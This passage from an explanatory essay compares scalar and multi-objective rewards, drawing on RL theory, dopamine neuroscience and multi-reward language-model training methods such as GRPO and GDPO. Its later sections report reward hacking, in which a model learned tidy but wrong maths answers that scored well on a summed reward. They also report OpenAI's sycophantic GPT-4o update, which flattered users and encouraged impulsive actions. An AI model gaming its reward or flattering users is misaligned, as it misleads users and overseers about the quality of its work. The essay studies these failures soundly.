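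Miura proved that this works for any set of acceptable policies in a finite environment, if the policies don't randomise and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. The number of rewards needed is never more than the number of unacceptable policies. A single reward with a minimum is enough only when no mixture of acceptable policies has the same average behaviour as a mixture of unacceptable ones. The spelling task doesn't meet this condition, since a coin toss between the consistent texts and a coin toss between the inconsistent ones both give British spelling half the time in each paragraph. Miura's method separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but doesn't rank the acceptable ones.

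### When the ranking has to change

Several of Vamplew and colleagues' other arguments don't depend on these theorems, because they concern what people need besides a ranking. For example, people's preferences change. An agent trained on one weighted sum of objectives has learned only about that sum, so if people later decide that energy use should count for more, its developers have to change the reward and retrain it. An agent that has learned about each objective separately could switch to new weights almost immediately.

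A defender of scalar rewards could reply that developers can train the agent under many different weights, always with a single reward, and include the weights in its input so that they can later tell it which ones apply. That would probably work for weights similar to those used in training, but someone would still have to score each objective separately to calculate the rewards.

Separate scores also help with explanations. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley imagine a robot that reports it went left because this halved the chance of hitting someone, though it took a few seconds longer. An agent that knows only the combined reward can report little more than that going left scored higher. In an example from the 2021 paper, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products could recognise that it doesn't know which trade-off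 people want, and ask them or shut down safely.

Their argument about safety is a less convincing case for several numbers. Silver and colleagues suggest that even a reward for collecting round pebbles could produce general intelligence, since the agent might learn to use tools, persuade people to help or build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips. But the pebble reward is dangerous because it omits everything else people care about. A list of rewards could omit the same things, and a single reward could include large penalties for harm. Vamplew and colleagues are right, though, that people may in practice find it easier to write down several simple objectives than one formula that captures them all.

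They also allow that an agent with one external reward might develop separate internal signals, much as evolution produced animals with separate drives, but they think it is more practical to build in separate objectives from the start. Their preferred agent learns from a list of rewards, then chooses by turning the list into a single number with a formula for the user's preferences. So both sides use a single number to choose, but they disagree about whether the agent should have the list beforehand.

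### When neither option is better

All of this assumes that the options can be ranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that completeness rules out goals in which some values are incomparable, as happiness and justice may be, or in which two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast, have no common measure. The paper cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that things are comparable only in some respect: "A stick can't be greater than a billiard ball", though it can have more mass. Similarly, one reply can be more honest than another, but calling it better overall requires a further standard that covers both honesty and helpfulness.

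Hamidi and Deacon think evolution provides examples of things that can't be ranked, since grass and grasshoppers succeed in such different ways that neither is better. That may be true, but nobody has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper, and completeness is a condition on the preferences of someone choosing between outcomes.

Philosophers often test for incomparability with a small improvement. Suppose a careful judge can't say whether the blunt reply or the launch schedule is better. Adding a useful link to the blunt reply then raises its helpfulness from 2 to 2.1. If the two replies had been exactly equal, the improved blunt reply would now be better than the schedule. Many people would still be unable to say, which suggests that the replies were never equal. With the earlier weights of 1.0 and 0.5, however, the blunt reply now scores 10.05 and the schedule still scores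 10, so the scalar reward ranks the blunt reply higher.

The obvious reply is that a chatbot has to choose anyway. It can't send both answers or withhold a reply until the question is settled, and whatever it does will treat one answer as good enough. If its choices are consistent, we can describe them by giving each option a single number.

But having to choose doesn't require a complete ranking. A person can pick either of two incomparable options and still refuse anything clearly worse than one of them. We can represent this with several sets of weights, counting a reply as better only if it scores higher under all of them. Suppose honesty always has a weight of 1, but helpfulness could reasonably have any weight from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, the improved blunt reply gets 9.84 and the schedule gets 9. At 0.6, they get 10.26 and 11, so neither is better under every weight. The improved blunt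 reply still scores higher than the original under all of them. Economists have studied preferences like these since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility that doesn't require a complete ranking.

For a single choice, an arbitrary number does little harm, since either reply was acceptable. But training repeats the preference many times. If GRPO compares only these two replies and divides by the group's standard deviation, rewards of 10.05 and 10 give almost the same advantages as rewards of 10 and 0. A difference caused only by the choice of weights then changes the policy about as much as the difference between a good reply and a terrible one.

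## Does the brain learn from one number?

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty has to choose between food and water, even if the two are hard to compare. According to the leading theory of how animals learn to make such choices, the brain puts all rewards on one scale and learns from a single signal, carried by dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells release to influence others. If the theory is right, brains learn well from a scalar reward. However, dopamine neurons have turned out to be more varied than the theory predicts.

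### One error for every reward

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The usual formula comes from temporal difference learning, an algorithm from the 1980s. Each situation x has a value V(x), the total reward the animal can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(x') - V(x).$$

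Here r is the reward the animal has just received, x′ is its new situation, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Suppose a flash of light comes before a drink of juice worth 1, and ignore discounting. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice causes an error of 1. After many repetitions the flash has a value of 1. The flash now causes an error of 1 because the animal couldn't foresee it. The juice causes an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1.

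In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains follow this pattern. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55% to 80% of the neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it dropped when the expected reward did not come. Steinberg and colleagues later tested whether this signal causes learning. Animals normally learn little about a new cue if an older one already predicts the reward, because there is no prediction error. When the researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats learned about the new cue anyway.

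The error resembles the advantage in language-model training, which is also a reward minus an expectation. In the classical account, dopamine neurons broadcast the same error across the striatum, a brain region that helps select actions. If value is a weighted sum of features of the situation, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,\delta\,\phi_i,$$

where α is the learning rate. As in a language model, one number scales the update, and the features present determine which weights change. The animal therefore won't credit the juice to a sound that never occurred. But an error of 1 could have come from food or from water.

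The argument for a single number is that an animal choosing between food and water must rank them, which requires a common scale, often called a common currency. The difference between two values on that scale is a single number. The scale has to be subjective, because food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, and *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* says the dopamine signal should reflect subjective value. Anatomy also seems to fit this argument, since a fairly small number of dopamine neurons send branches over large areas of the brain.

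Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that Uchida's team at Harvard stimulated certain neurons in the striatum of mice. Dopamine neurons responded with a burst and then a delayed inhibition, which roughly subtracts what just happened from what is happening now. Patterned stimulation had this effect even in untrained mice. This finding supports the reward-learning formula, but a brain could contain many copies of the circuit, each handling a different reward.

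### Different neurons, different errors

In 2019, Engelhard, Witten, Daw and colleagues found a problem for the classical account. Mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze in which towers appeared on the left and right, and earned water by turning towards the side with more towers. On the way to the turn, some dopamine neurons responded to towers on one side, and others to the mouse's position or movements. Their responses to the water were much more alike. Daw said in The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* that the classical model couldn't explain the data, although it had seemed certain to.

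Daw, Witten and colleagues then proposed that each dopamine neuron receives only some of the features. If there are N channels, the error in channel i is

$$\delta_i = \frac{r}{N} + w_i\big(\gamma\phi_i(x') - \phi_i(x)\big).$$

The neurons share the reward equally, but each has its own part of the predicted value. Suppose one neuron follows the mouse's position, which contributes 0.4 to the value, and another follows the towers, which contribute 0.3. A new tower raises the towers' contribution to 0.5, so the tower neuron signals 0.2 and the position neuron signals 0. If the mouse then gets a reward of 1, each neuron's share is 0.5, so the position neuron signals 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the tower neuron signals 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Without the reward, they would signal −0.4 and −0.5. The reward therefore adds 0.5 to both signals, even though only the tower neuron responded to the new tower.

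The model also predicts that a neuron tuned to left-hand towers should respond more when the left already has more towers, because another tower there makes a correct choice more likely. The recordings showed this difference, which a purely visual response would not explain. One critic, Joshua Dudman, told The Transmitter that the model fits the data only qualitatively.

The separate errors still add up to the classical one. In the example, the errors of 0.1 and 0 add up to 0.1, which is the reward of 1 minus the expected 0.9. The maze results are therefore evidence that the brain divides up its prediction, but not that it has several kinds of reward, since the mice were working only for water.

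Some dopamine signals seem to reflect more than the amount of reward. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that rats' dopamine neurons fired more both when the rats got extra drops of a drink and when its flavour unexpectedly changed. The signal also varies between brain regions. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) found that dopamine release mostly reflected prediction errors in the striatum, but mostly reflected how intense a stimulus was in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala.

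A few researchers would replace the theory. Vijay Namboodiri argues that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. His model predicted dopamine release better than the classical one in 11 experiments, although Joe Paton says other versions of the classical model can explain most of the same data. If Namboodiri is right, the variety among dopamine neurons is weaker evidence about how many rewards the brain learns from.

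### When a thirsty animal becomes hungry

An animal's needs change, which gives it a reason to keep food and water apart. In the model of Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and adds them up according to present need:

$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(x') - V_i(x), \qquad V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x).$$

Here i is a kind of reward, such as water, and m_i is how much the animal currently needs it. Suppose a stream offers 8 units of water and 1 of food, and an orchard offers 2 of water and 6 of food. A thirsty animal gives water a weight of 1 and food a weight of 0.2, and a hungry one does the reverse.

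| Place | Water | Food | Value when thirsty | Value when hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | 8 | 1 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| Orchard | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

An animal that learned only pooled values while thirsty remembers 8.2 for the stream and 3.2 for the orchard. It can't tell from the 8.2 how much came from water. When the animal becomes hungry, it still heads for the stream, where the reward is now worth 2.6, giving a prediction error of −5.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stream's value drops only to 7.64. If the animal always goes where the value is higher, it will visit the stream 22 times before trying the orchard. An animal with separate values only has to change the weights to choose the orchard at once.

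If an animal's needs never changed, its weighted values would add up to the pooled value, and keeping them separate would not affect its choices.

Rats can make this kind of switch. In an experiment that Millidge and colleagues simulate, rats learned that one lever signalled sugar solution and another signalled unpleasantly salty water. Researchers then gave them drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, although they had only learned to associate it with an unpleasant taste. A pooled value for that lever would have stayed negative until they tasted the salt again. Millidge and colleagues can explain the switch with their new model, but they have to assume that the rats had been tracking salt separately all along.

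The rats might instead have remembered that the lever led to salt and worked out that salt was now good. Or they might have stored how often each situation follows each other one, which would let them recalculate values for any new reward. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of object, this second method did about as well as separate values but had to store 1,296 numbers instead of 108. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that rats keep more than a single pooled value, but weaker evidence that they do so by storing separate values.

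Dopamine responses can adjust without relearning. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced the dopamine response to a food cue, before the rats had experienced the cue and the devalued food together again. It made no difference whether they had filled up on the food the cue signaled or a different one, so this result doesn't require a separate channel for each food.

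### How separate are the channels?

The brain can only learn separate values for different rewards if its error signals also differ between those rewards. Otherwise, training would mix the values together. Millidge and colleagues looked for such errors in recordings from a monkey that saw cues for various amounts of juice and banana. Of 19 dopamine neurons, 7 responded differently depending on the type of reward. Two fired much less after the cue for the larger piece of banana, even though it was one of the monkey's two favourite rewards. However, most neurons responded to some mixture of the two reward types, and the data come from only one animal.

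Neurons can learn distinct values from mixed errors, just as the two-pigment eye can separate wavelength from intensity with overlapping receptors. In a simulation by Millidge and colleagues, neurons with randomly mixed errors still learned the right values for juice and banana.

Mouse recordings suggest that how much dopamine neurons mix food and water signals depends on the stage of eating or drinking. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (Grove, Gray and colleagues, 2022) reports that 39% of the dopamine neurons recorded became active about ten minutes after thirsty mice started drinking, as water reached the blood. Nutrients in the gut activated different neurons, and a neuron's response to water did not predict its response to nutrients.

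Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, found that 62% of dopamine neurons in thirsty mice and 72% in hungry ones responded to both a sound that predicted food and a sound that predicted water. Hunger strengthened the response to the food sound, and thirst strengthened the response to the water sound. Switching on hunger-promoting neurons in well-fed mice also strengthened the response to the food sound but not to the water sound. A general boost to the dopamine neurons would have strengthened both responses, so the brain probably weights the food and water signals by need before they reach those neurons.

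In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) found that activating the same hunger neurons also increased the dopamine response to food but reduced the response to cocaine. They leave open whether hunger acts on food-specific dopamine neurons or changes the inputs to neurons that respond to many rewards.

### When separate values don't add up

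Keeping separate values creates a new problem, which Mahajan and Seymour (2025) try to solve in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*. Suppose the left path leads to a second choice, between 8 units of water and 8 of food, while the right path gives 5 of each. If water and food each have a weight of 0.5, the left path is worth 4, because the animal can take only one of the two rewards, and the right path is worth 5.

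If the animal learns the best it could do for each reward separately, the left path gets a value of 8 for water and 8 for food. The weighted sum is 8, so the animal goes left. Both values are correct, but they assume different second choices.

Learning from what the animal actually does avoids this error but causes another, which Mahajan and Seymour say affects the basic version of Reward Bases. A thirsty animal that goes left always picks the water, so its food value for that path falls towards 0. When it becomes hungry and changes its weights, it goes right for 5 units of food and misses the 8 on the left. The weights change instantly, but the values they combine still reflect what the animal did when it was thirsty.

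Mahajan and Seymour propose that dopamine serves a slightly different goal, which is reward minus a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving. The value of a situation then becomes a smoothed maximum over the available actions:

$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \pi_d(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

Here, s is the situation, Q(s,a) is the value of action a in it, π_d is the probability of that action under the default behaviour, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In the paper's simulations, separate values learned this way stayed stable when priorities changed. The paper also proves that the values combine correctly when the rewards are combined by a smoothed maximum. With τ = 1 and equal weights, 10 units of water and no food would count as about 9.3, and 5 units of each would count as 5. An ordinary average gives 5 in both cases, so the proof applies to an animal that cares less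 about balance than one that averages its rewards.

### Choosing without a value

Mahajan and Seymour still think the brain needs a single number to guide its final choice. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that it usually computes one. Someone choosing between an orange and a car can consider whether they are thirsty or need to travel, without calculating what either is worth. People looking for a flat may compare the rents first and look at location only if the rents are similar. Such shortcuts can produce circular preferences, which no consistent set of values could explain.

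Hayden and Niv also point out that an animal can learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. If four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the animal may end up with action strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses correctly, but the strengths don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues supports this idea. People learned which of two options brought a reward more often, and which of two others brought a punishment less often. Later, they tended to choose the better of the punishing options over the worse of the rewarding ones. This makes sense if they had learned to pick one option in each pair and avoid the other, but not if they were comparing the options' values.

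Hayden and Niv accept that many neurons' activity rises and falls with value, but value also correlates with attention, planned movements and the identity of the reward. They suggest a stricter test. If neurons represent amounts on a common scale, two new offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice together should produce the same response as one offer of 0.2 millilitres.

Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) offer evidence for the other side in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*. They trained monkeys for several years to bid for juice under rules that penalized inaccurate bids. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids. The juice's identity can't explain this variation, because the juice didn't change. But the task required the monkeys to put a value on the juice,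 and Hayden and Niv agree that brains can do this when they need to. Also, because the experiment used only juice, it can't show that food and water share a scale.

Even if Hayden and Niv are right about choice, the brain might still learn from one number. Their main example of learning without option values uses a single prediction error, and they acknowledge that adding up different rewards over time assumes a common scale. Reward Bases instead uses several prediction errors during learning and one total when the animal chooses.

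The evidence for several learning channels is clearest in insects. Millidge and colleagues cite studies in which different dopamine neurons in fruit flies responded to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli, mostly within separate compartments of the brain. Mammals also have at least partly different signals for different rewards, but many of their dopamine neurons already combine them. The brain has to finish combining the signals before the animal moves, since the animal can't walk to a stream and an orchard at once, but it may do so by letting actions compete instead of calculating a total. In either case, the rats must have kept some record of salt apart from how bad it tasted, or they could not have changed their response to the lever before tasting salt again.

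## What happens when language models are trained on a sum of rewards?

Brains seem to keep at least some rewards separate while they learn. Companies that train language models usually combine theirs before the model learns from them, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a weighted sum as the common method. Kimi k1.5's developers, for example, combined an automatic check of answers, a learned reward model and a reward for length. The review warns that one component of the sum can dominate training. This has happened both in experiments and in ChatGPT, but it is harder to say whether using a single number was to blame.

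### Neat answers that were wrong

Yuan and colleagues, who coined the term "profile aliasing", trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 maths problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and each answer could earn up to 1 point on each of three rewards:

- Accuracy: 1 point if the final answer was correct.
- Format: 1 point if the response had a marked reasoning section, then a marked answer section, and nothing else.
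- Length: 1 point for up to 2,800 tokens, falling steadily to 0 at the limit of 3,000.

Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model had learned to write much shorter, well-formatted responses that were mostly wrong.

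Yuan and colleagues blame this partly on aliasing. A correct answer of acceptable length but in the wrong format earns 2 points, and so does a wrong answer with the right format and length. GRPO reinforces both equally, although the wrong answer is much easier to produce.

They call the next stage "shortcut lock-in". When all eight answers to a problem are wrong but tidy, each gets 2 points and every advantage is zero. If one of them were correct as well as tidy, it would still get a large advantage, about 2.5. But a model that has stopped reasoning at length rarely finds such an answer, so it has little chance to recover.

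Aliasing can't be the whole explanation. Only an answer that satisfies all three requirements earns 3 points, so the sum ranks the best answers first. But it also rewards a safe wrong answer quite well. Suppose the model can either write a short wrong answer, which always earns 2 points, or reason at length. With probability p, long reasoning leads to a correct, complete answer worth 3 points. Otherwise the model runs out of tokens before giving an answer and earns nothing. Long reasoning then earns 3p on average, which beats the short answer only if p is more than 2/3. On problems hard enough that p is below 2/3, a model that maximises the sum should write the short wrong answer.

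*FedMOA* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in separate training runs, where format rewards quickly neared their maximum while accuracy stayed much lower and kept fluctuating.

### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the weights as training proceeds. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, gives each reward a priority score that is the product of three factors:

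$$U_i = S_i V_i P_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{K\,U_i}{\sum_j U_j}.$$

Here K is the number of rewards, and w_i is the weight on reward i. S_i is larger when that reward's recent average lags behind the others, V_i when the reward varies a lot relative to its average, and P_i when it has stopped improving or is getting worse. The formula for the lag is

$$S_i = \ln\left(1 + e^{k(\bar\mu - \mu_i)}\right),$$

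where μ_i is the recent average of reward i, μ̄ is the mean of these averages, and k sets how strongly the method reacts. The maths runs used k = 5.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, and format and length each average 0.8. The overall mean is 0.6, so S is ln(1 + e²), or about 2.13, for accuracy and ln(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31, for each of the others. If V and P are the same for all three rewards, the weights become 2.32 for accuracy and 0.34 for each of the others. A short wrong answer now earns only 0.68, and long reasoning has a higher expected reward whenever its chance of success is above about 23%.

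The table shows average scores, each out of 100, on three sets of competition maths problems. "Recent improvers" is an existing method that gives more weight to the rewards that have improved most.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Recent improvers | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
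| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Adaptive weights gave the best accuracy, and training with fixed weights made the model worse at maths. But fixed equal weights gave a higher mean of the three scores, which is what training on an equal-weight sum is meant to maximise. Anyone who still prefers the adaptive weights must think that accuracy matters more than format or length, in which case equal weights were the wrong choice.

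Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Accuracy rose to 45.9, still well below the untrained model. With these weights, a correct answer that fails on both format and length gets 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that passes on both. A heavier weight on accuracy would have broken the tie. When the adaptive method used the same weights as a standing preference, accuracy reached 60.2, which suggests that adapting the weights helps beyond simply favouring accuracy.

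Adding up the rewards did not cause the same collapse under every training algorithm. With the same fixed equal weights, Proximal Policy Optimization, which also learns from one total per answer, reached an accuracy of 54.3, compared with 37.5 for GRPO. It scored lower than GRPO on format and length, at 53.5 and 55.8, so it may have stayed more accurate partly because it had moved less towards the shortcut. These figures come from single runs, so small differences may be chance, but the adaptive method beat fixed weights on accuracy at every setting the researchers tried.

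The same imbalance appeared when they trained models to answer questions and cite their sources. In one case, the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, "Rob Davies". The model cited the relevant document and wrote fluently about the Department of Trade and Industry but never gave the name. For Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive weights raised average correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4, so both rewards could improve at once.

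Adaptive weights made much less difference when the three rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, as scored by a reward model. Qwen's average rose only from 78.9 to 79.5. These scores mostly rise and fall together, so few answers score high on one and low on another, and answers with the same sum usually have similar scores on all three.

### What GRPO loses by adding and by dividing

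GRPO adds up each output's rewards, then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the output's advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO*, an NVIDIA paper, that this discards useful information. Suppose a model writes two outputs to a prompt, and each can earn 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. Totals of 1 and 2 give the same advantages, and so do totals of 0 and 2, because the gap between the totals and the standard deviation both double.

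Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), subtracts and divides for each reward separately, then adds the results. An output that scores higher on both rewards now gets 0.7071 twice, for a total of 1.4142. GDPO then rescales the sums across all the prompts in a batch to keep the size of the updates steady. The table omits this rescaling and shows the advantage of the second output in each pair. The first output's advantage is the same number with the opposite sign.

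| Profiles (correctness, format) | Totals | GRPO | GRPO without dividing | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0, 2 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing causes the loss that Liu and colleagues highlight, because it hides whether an output won by 1 point or by 2. Leaving out the division restores that distinction. In this example, GDPO's advantages equal the undivided ones multiplied by 1.41.

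Adding causes a different loss, aliasing, and none of the three methods avoids it here: the two outputs in the last row always tie.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, make the distinction clear by writing GRPO's advantage as

$$A_i = g\,(R_i - \bar R).$$

R_i is an output's total reward, R̄ is the group's average total, and g is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Because g is the same for every output in the group, it can make all of the group's updates larger or smaller, but it can't create or remove a tie within the group.

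Changing the size of the updates can do a lot of damage, though. *OrderGrad* (2026) trained a model with GRPO using 1 point for a correct answer minus a length penalty of at most 0.2. Every correct answer scored at least 0.8 and every wrong one at most 0, so the two never tied. Yet the model performed poorly and its outputs collapsed.

Division may explain this. Suppose both answers to a hard problem are wrong, one with 1,024 tokens and the other with 2,048. With the paper's limit of 3,072 tokens, the penalties are about 0.07 and 0.13. Dividing turns this gap into advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, as large as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. On problems the model can't solve, it would then learn mainly to write shorter answers.

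### GDPO as a change of weights

With more than two outputs, GDPO can separate some profiles that have the same total. Its advantage for output j, before the batch step, is

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,(r_{k,j} - \bar r_k),$$

where r_{k,j} is the output's score on reward k, r̄_k is the group's average on that reward, and σ_k is the group's standard deviation on it. Within one group, this is still a weighted sum, but with weights of w_k/σ_k in place of w_k.

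Suppose the three replies to the owner of the money-losing business plan are scored with a weight of 1.0 for honesty and 0.5 for helpfulness. The blunt reply and the launch schedule both total 10, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO breaks the tie because it scales each reward by its own standard deviation among the three replies, which is 3.06 for honesty and 4.62 for helpfulness. It gives the blunt reply an advantage of 0.80, the schedule 0.36 and the vague reply −1.16.

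But GDPO scores the blunt reply higher because these particular replies differ less in honesty than in helpfulness, not because anyone decided it was better. Suppose the third reply had instead been a useful lie, with 0 for honesty and 6 for helpfulness. Honesty would then vary more than helpfulness, and GDPO would give the schedule 0.57 and the blunt reply 0.46. Changing the third reply would reverse the order of the other two, much as a third option can under the Borda count. If the judge thought the schedule and the blunt reply were equally good, GRPO's tie was correct.

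Changing the weights like this can still help. It makes both rare successes and rare failures count for more. If one of eight answers is correct and four have the right format, GDPO gives a point of accuracy about 1.5 times as much weight as a point of format. It gives the length reward a similar boost when only one of the eight answers exceeds a length limit.

Liu and colleagues also mention a group of three outputs that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so that all three totals are 1. They expect GDPO to produce non-zero advantages here. Each reward does get non-zero advantages separately, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every output in a group.

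*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO can't distinguish reward profiles with equal weighted sums. If every output in a group is fixed except one, whose weighted total is s, the group's average and standard deviation depend only on s. That output's advantage is therefore a function of s, so two profiles with the same s must get the same advantage.

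With separate normalisation, the advantage is instead a sum of the form

$$A = w_1 f_1(r_1) + \dots + w_K f_K(r_K),$$

where each reward has its own curve. Profiles with equal totals usually get different advantages, because changing one score also changes that reward's standard deviation. Even so, this is a continuous rule that turns several scores into one, so it must give some other profiles the same advantage. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) accordingly classes GDPO as implicit reward weighting, since it combines the rewards before updating the policy.

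### Does normalising each reward separately help?

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must request the right software function with the right inputs. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model are averages over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
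| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

When the division was left out, the model never learned the format. This suggests that the main problem is not that dividing hides the size of a win, since leaving out the division should then have helped. A likely reason for the failure is that correctness can vary by 6 points and format by only 1, so without division the groups that differ in correctness produce much larger updates. Dividing enlarges the small format differences in groups whose outputs are equally right or wrong. Enlarging small differences was harmful in the length-penalty example but seems to have been useful here.

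The researchers trained three models on maths, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They compared GDPO with GRPO on five benchmarks per model, for a total of 15 comparisons. Models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often in all 15, and were more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. On AIME, a difficult competition, the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before this training it had scored 29.8%, but had exceeded the length limit on 91.5% of its answers, which GDPO reduced to 6.5%. All three models became less accurate on AIME with either method, and much of GDPO's advantage there came from a smaller drop in accuracy.

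On coding tasks with one reward for passing tests and another for passing them within the length limit, models trained with GDPO passed more tests than those trained with GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When the researchers added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but the GDPO models' code had fewer errors and their responses exceeded the length limit less often.

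Hu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from GDPO when they trained four sizes of a coding model on a sum of seven rewards and measured the average share of problems each model solved. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest, 7 billion parameters. Their own method beat both at every size, GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. This method keeps the plain sum of the rewards and changes only the number that GRPO divides by. Like GRPO, it gives equal advantages to outputs in the same group with equal totals, so its gains can't have come from distinguishing between those outputs. Some of GDPO's benefit may likewise come from better-sized updates.

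Ye and colleagues found a much larger effect in image captioning. Their rewards measured how much of a caption was true, how much of a reference caption it included and how well it read. When they normalised each reward separately, a 3-billion-parameter model improved on all three of their benchmarks. When they added the rewards before normalising, it scored below the untrained model on all three, and its captions were less than half as long as with separate normalisation. Both versions trained on one advantage per caption, so reducing the rewards to a single number can't explain the difference.

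A badly designed reward did about as much harm as summing the rewards. The original reward counted a statement as true only if it was also about something a person could point to in the picture. When Ye and colleagues removed this rule but kept the separate normalisation, the model began to fill its captions with remarks about the "enduring beauty of nature". On two of the three benchmarks, it did worse than the model trained on the plain sum.

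### Paying for length only when the answer is right

If one reward is much easier to earn than another, adjusting their weights may have little effect. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, hoping the model would prioritize correct answers. The share of overlong answers barely changed. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, and not in every test.

A different rule, which gave the point for length only to correct answers, worked better. Under the plain sum, a long correct answer and a short wrong one both earn 1 point. Under the new rule, the short wrong answer earns nothing, while a long correct answer still earns 1 and a short correct answer still earns 2. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, switching to the new rule raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. The share of overlong answers also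 rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but stayed below the 85.6% seen before training.

This rule gives the learner no extra numbers. It still confuses profiles, since every wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, but people who mainly want correct answers won't mind that. The same idea would have given short wrong answers no reward in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

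In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how memory was used and included newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

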